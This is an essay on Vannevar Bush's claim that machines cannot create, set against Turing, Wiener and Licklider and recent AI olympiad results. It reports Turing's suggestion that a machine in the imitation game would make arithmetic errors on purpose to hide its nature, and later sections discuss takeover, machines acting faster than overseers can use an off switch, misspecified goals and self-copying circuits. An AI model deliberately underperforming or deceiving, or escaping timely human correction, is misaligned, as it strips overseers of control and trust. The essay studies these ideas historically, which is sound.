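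People chose the problems, but the contest sets new ones every year, and nobody gave the systems a plan for solving each one. The systems must therefore mostly have chosen the methods and the known results to build on. Bush had called this selection of "the data and the process" the creative part of logical work. The proofs are also far too long to find by trying everything. Whatever one calls it, the systems did the job that Bush had given to intuitive judgment.

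If the argument about rules was Bush's, his mistake was to think of a rule as something a person writes down before the machine starts. The systems learned in training to choose a method for a new problem, without anyone writing a rule for it. Shannon's mouse, which Bush admired, was a very small example of the same thing, since nobody gave it the route through the maze.

Bush could still argue that choosing the problem is work for people. His 1945 formula does not mention this choice, but his memoir gives the argument some support. If a useful invention is bound to appear once the problem is clear, then making the problem clear is a large part of the achievement. The olympiad results show systems solving problems that people gave them, so they are not evidence either way on whether a machine can find a new problem worth solving.

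The results also went against Bush's expectation that a logic machine would make no more slips than an adding machine. A day after releasing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Three is a small share, but a sign error is a slip in the routine work that Bush thought it safest to hand over.

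William Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, argued that the main goal of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, not to find proofs. He gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. He thought the controversy over it arose mostly because people wanted a proof they could understand, rather than because they doubted the result. His argument doesn't support Bush's claim about choosing a method. It is more relevant to mature thought, the work between having a result and making it common knowledge, because somebody still has to grasp what a proof means after a machine has found it.

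Bush would probably have sympathised with Thurston's view that the goal of mathematics is for people to understand it, given how much he made of the mechanic who learned calculus from the differential analyzer. If that is the goal, then however well a machine explains a proof, people still have to understand it themselves, just as they have to do their own exercise. Thurston's argument is about the purpose of mathematics, and it implies no limit on what a machine can do.

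Bush's forecast that machines will always be barred from art is harder to test. A new proof can reach into the unknown, whether a person or a machine finds it, but Bush also asked for beauty and versatility and gave no way of recognising them. One clear counterexample would refute the "always", but someone would first have to show that a proof is the kind of thing he meant. Machines that choose their own methods of proof make his forecast look much less likely to hold, though they don't quite refute it. They don't refute his sentence about mature thought either, if he meant it as a description of 1945.

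### Machines that "think for him"

In a filmed interview, Bush told John Fitch that the analytical machine would supplement a man's thinking and "think for him", and he sounded pleased at the prospect. He expected this to change people's grasp of the world as much as earlier machines had changed physical work. He had gone further in "Memex II", quoted by Barnet, calling the coming "mental revolution" far more important than the industrial one. In the introduction to *Analytical Machines*, MIT's transcript of the clip, a speaker named Kahn, presumably the Paul Kahn who edited the memex essays, dates the film to 1964 and names the programme as *MIT Science Reporter*. He describes it as the only known time Bush publicly discussed anything like the memex outside the printed articles.

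When Bush wrote of a machine thinking for its owner, he most likely meant that it would work on the owner's behalf, not in the owner's place. He used the phrase right after "supplement", and in 1945 he had compared the mathematician's machine to a car engine, which moves the car but does not choose the road.

Fitch then asked whether Bush saw dangers in relying more and more on machines "to think for us". "No, I don't see any," Bush replied, and he made fun of writers who imagine self-reproducing machines taking over civilisation, calling their stories fairy tales. His reply addressed takeover rather than the reliance Fitch had asked about. He did not discuss how people can lose a skill by relying on a machine, even if machines never take over.

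Martin Rudorfer, a computer scientist at Aston University, portrays a much gloomier Bush in an article for The Conversation, which Live Science and Stuff (2025) reprinted. Rudorfer says that Bush, in *Pieces of the Action*, lamented "machines that think for us — or worse, control us", and contrasts this with Bush's 1945 dream of machines that would think with people. He gives no page number, and the line has no known source apart from his article and its reprints.

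The line also fits badly with other passages in the memoir. Bush wrote that the memex had been on his mind for a quarter of a century, and that he had watched new developments in electronics and logic "to see how they might help bring it to reality" (quoted in Barnet). He was cheerful about factory work. He conceded that the automatic loom had probably turned some workers into automatons, but thought that some later machinery, though by no means all, had the opposite effect. He wrote that the operator of a tape-controlled milling machine earned his pay mainly by intellectual skill, and that companies chose people for a fully mechanised line for their ability to cope when something went wrong.

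The supposed lament contradicts the interview almost phrase for phrase. Bush may have changed his mind between 1964 and 1970, and a mostly cheerful book can contain a gloomy passage. But until someone finds the lament in the book, it should not be attributed to him or taken as a sign that he came to fear replacement.

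## How Turing and Wiener answered the same question

Bush gave no argument for his claim that machines cannot create. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both examined claims of this kind in detail between 1950 and 1964. Turing had proved in 1936 that mechanical logic has a limit, and Wiener had urged Bush in 1940 to build a digital machine. Neither man found a fixed boundary between machine work and human thought. Wiener, like Bush, still wanted people to keep the final judgment, but for a different reason.

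### Whether a machine can originate anything

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a digital computer took the man's place. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes, compared with 50% by guessing.

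In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a player takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing didn't comment on the error there, but he explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. Bush, by contrast, valued calculating machines because they didn't make mistakes.

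The interrogator in Turing's game judges a machine only by its answers, not by how it produces them. This matters for Bush's denial, in "Science Pauses", that the brain works by computation. Turing agreed that the nervous system is continuous and so differs from a digital machine, but he thought an interrogator could not exploit the difference. His example was a differential analyser, the kind of machine Bush had built, which would give a slightly wrong answer if asked for the value of π. A digital computer could not predict that exact answer, but it could pick 3.14 with probability 0.55 and nearby values less often, and the interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart. A differential analyser is a simple continuous machine, and a brain might be much harder to imitate. Still, even if Bush was right about how the brain works, he could be wrong about what a digital machine can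 do.

On originality, Turing mainly answered Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing pointed out that her sentence does not say "only", though the word is often added. He replied that Lovelace had lacked evidence that a machine could originate things. Babbage's design was universal, so with enough speed and storage it could imitate any other digital machine, including any that could originate things. Turing also argued that nobody can be certain their own "really new" work did not grow out of what a teacher taught them.

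Turing also reported that machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had calculated carelessly. This is weak evidence of originality, since the answer to a long sum can surprise the person who set it. His better point was that people tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it, and so they see no value in "the mere working out of consequences". Bush's account of repetitive thought can lead readers to make the same mistake. Someone who chooses the data and method may still not know what follows from them.

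Turing observed that people usually offer no support for claims that a machine will never do some particular thing. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job. That explanation would fit Bush, who had spent decades building such machines, though Turing's guess about the source of the belief doesn't refute it.

Turing also discussed art. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet out of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing imagined questioning the machine about its poem. When asked whether "a winter's day" would do instead of "a summer's day", the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. If it could keep this up, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance. The questioning could not settle whether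 the machine felt anything, but it would test whether the machine could discuss its poem sensibly, which is more than Bush offered for his claim about art.

### What learning changes

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and he put most of his hope in learning. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write that much. He proposed instead to write a simple program, like the mind of a child, and teach it. Reward signals would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever had led up to them, and punishment signals would make it less likely. These signals carry little information, so the teacher would also give orders in a symbolic language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his method was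 too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success.

Turing disagreed with Bush most clearly about whether a machine could choose its own method. At each stage of a logical argument, Turing wrote, the rules permit a great many next steps, and choosing among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner", even when both reason soundly. Bush, who called this choice intuitive judgment, would have agreed. But Turing thought a machine could choose by following further rules, such as dropping a method once another had proved quicker. A teacher could supply some of these rules, and the machine could arrive at others by generalising from experience.

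Turing therefore rejects Bush's first premise, that choosing the data and the process is creative, unlike the later steps. He accepts that the later steps follow rules and that machines can follow rules, but he thinks the choice also follows rules, so a machine could make it too.

Turing argued that a machine can change its own rules without contradiction because the rules that govern its learning stay fixed, while the rules it learns have only "an ephemeral validity". He suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. He also noted that the machine's teacher will often have little idea of what is going on inside it. So if Bush kept intuition out of machines because nobody can write down a rule for it, Turing's reply is that the teacher doesn't need to write one.

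Turing also recommended some random trial and error. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, for example, one can count up from 51 or pick numbers at random. Counting is faster here, since it reaches 81, the only answer, on the 31st try, while random picking takes about 150 tries on average. Turing thought random search would do better in learning, where many different kinds of behaviour would satisfy the teacher.

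Bush also wanted machines to learn, but he asked less of them. His learning memex extended its owner's trails of linked records. In a passage reproduced on *Key Quotes*, a web page about him, he wanted a library that would "automatically improve by reason of its use". A lawyer who looked up a reference would find comments from colleagues who had consulted it before, and could add another, so people would do all the learning and the machine would store the results. He conceded that this would have to start where the users had no conflict of interest.

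### A program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts), and Wiener repeatedly cited it as his evidence that machines can outdo their designers. As Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the program rates each legal move on features of good play, such as command of the board, freedom to move and number of pieces. It multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total.

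Suppose move A rates 2 for command, 1 for mobility and 1 for pieces, while move B rates 1, 2 and 3. Wiener mentions 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as possible weightings.

| Weights (command : mobility : pieces) | Score of move A | Score of move B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 4 : 4 | 18 + 4 + 4 = 26 | 9 + 8 + 12 = 29 | B |
| 10 : 3 : 2 | 20 + 3 + 2 = 25 | 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 | A |

A program with fixed weights always makes the same choice in a given position, so an opponent who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it. A learning program reviews its past games and changes its weights to favour positions that tended to lead to wins, so a trick that worked before may stop working.

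Wiener reported that after a day or so of this the program beat Samuel fairly consistently. Samuel was no expert, and with some instruction and practice he learned to beat it. Wiener argued that Samuel could not have foreseen all the program's new habits, or he would have won easily. That doesn't quite follow, because a person can understand a program completely and still lose because it calculates faster. Better evidence is that the program got its winning weights from the games, not from Samuel.

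Turing would have seen success at a game like chess as an early step, because he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He suggested two ways to start, playing chess and teaching a machine with good sense organs to understand English, and he thought people should try both.

Wiener's prediction was narrower. He expected learning machines to succeed wherever there is a clear test of success, as in a game with fixed rules. He doubted that they could learn a good policy where the rules keep changing, and his example was the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs and the queen changes the rules during play. Wiener (1960) reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that his friends expected chess machines to reach master level within 10 to 25 years, and people to then lose interest in chess.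 Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, earned a master's rating in 1983, near the end of that range, but people did not lose interest in the game.

Bush left no comment on Samuel's program in the texts that Barnet and others quote. To keep his boundary where it was, he would have to call checkers repetitive thought and say that Samuel did the creative part by picking the features. That defence was fair in 1960, and Wiener himself conceded that the list of features might be rigid. It fails for AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no list of features chosen by people, and it learned to beat one of the strongest existing chess programs by playing against itself. Bush could then argue only that people chose the game and decided what counts as winning. Wiener thought people were most likely to go wrong in making those choices.

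### Who should decide, and what could go wrong

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, expected thinking machines to outstrip people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article that quotes the passage, relates it to how people feel about whether building such machines is sensible, and notes that Turing had in mind intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He may have been partly teasing them. The quoted passage is a weak forecast because it gives no date and no mechanism by which machines would gain power, but it does mean that he saw no guarantee that people would stay in charge.

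A year earlier, Turing had briefly answered the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate. He thought people who held it needed consolation more than refutation, since disliking a result does not make it impossible. If Bush was "defending against materialism", as Nyce and Kahn suggest, the same answer applies to him.

At first, Wiener thought the danger came from people. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, discussed a machine imagined by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, that would collect data on a whole society and govern it. In the 1954 revision, Wiener wrote that such a machine was far too crude to take over by itself, and that the real danger was that some people would use it to control the rest. But he was already uneasy about machines that learn, which he wrote would "in no way be obliged" to make decisions that people would have made or would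 accept.

By 1960 Wiener had developed this unease into a thesis. He argued that machines were already overcoming some of their designers' limitations, which could make them dangerous as well as effective. A designer may be able to work out why a machine did something, but perhaps only long after the damage is done. An off switch is not enough, because someone has to know in time to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who cannot stand because his muscles, though healthy, send back no information about their position. His industrial example was a bottle factory set to maximise output, which bankrupts an owner who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

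Wiener pointed out that none of this requires a machine to be cleverer than people. The bottle factory does only what Bush would have called repetitive, rather than creative, work. Limiting machines to such work gives no protection here, because they can still act faster than people can correct them, or follow instructions that nobody has thought through.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better check beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a magic charm for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The practical case he feared was nuclear war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games.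 If the rules for winning the game left out national survival, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country. Learning does not remove this problem, because it makes the machine better at winning without changing the definition of winning that people gave it.

Wiener came closest to Bush's division of labour in *God and Golem, Inc.* He thought the brain's chief advantage was its ability to work with vague ideas, and he gave poems, novels and paintings as examples of work with material that "any computer would have to reject as formless". But he was discussing the computers of his own day. In 1960 he had written that it was unsafe to say exactly where the brain was superior, and that the level at which it kept its lead might keep rising.

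Wiener wanted people to keep making the judgments, whatever machines could do, because people are responsible for the results. In translation, a machine could offer several versions of a sentence and an expert could choose one. In medicine, a machine could pick out signs for a doctor, who would make the diagnosis. Wiener thought people would be tempted to give up this responsibility, because a machine that looks objective lets them avoid blame for a terrible decision. He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that each can believe he did not fire a fatal shot. Bush assumed that judgment would stay with people because machines could not exercise it, but people can hand a decision to a machine even if it is unfit to make it.

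Bush's and Wiener's remarks about cars show how they differed. Bush had compared the mathematician's machine to a car engine, which leaves the driver free to think about something else. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree, so he would have to keep watching the road. He warned that machines would not provide "a comfortable hammock" and would make heavier demands on people's honesty and intelligence.

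In his filmed interview, Bush laughed off self-reproducing machines as fairy tales. Wiener took both seriously, and *God and Golem, Inc.* describes how one machine could copy what another does. Someone feeds the same random electrical noise into an unknown machine and a set of standard circuits, whose outputs have unit strength and are uncorrelated with each other. They then multiply the machine's output by each circuit's output and average each product over time. If the machine's output is 3w₁ − 2w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are two of the circuits' outputs, the averages for those circuits are 3 and −2. Combining the circuits in those proportions makes a second machine that does the same job, and Wiener noted that the measurements could be used to adjust the circuits without human help. This makes self-reproduction less fanciful than Bush implied, though it doesn't show whether the copies would take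 over.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became a leading figure in computing, took a position between Bush's and Turing's. He timed his own technical work in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) therefore proposed a partnership in which the computer would do this routine work while people set the goals, formed hypotheses and judged the results. Bush would have recognised the arrangement, but Licklider did not expect it to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider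 reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

### What Bush did worry about

Bush's main fear in 1945 was that good research would be lost in the mass of publications, as Mendel's had been. He also thought that progress required increasing specialisation, which made attempts to bridge the disciplines "correspondingly superficial". He suspected that even researchers who read conscientiously would be embarrassed if tested on what they remembered from the past month's reading. Bush proposed better machines as the remedy for these problems, whereas Wiener feared that machines would act before people understood what the machines were doing.

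"As We May Think" does not warn that machines might escape human control, and neither do the passages Barnet quotes from the late essays. That fits Bush's cheerful answers in the interview. The memoir may contain such a warning, because Rudorfer attributes a line about control to it, but that line is unconfirmed. The obvious place left to look is "Man's Thinking Machines", a 1963 paper that Barnet lists but does not quote.
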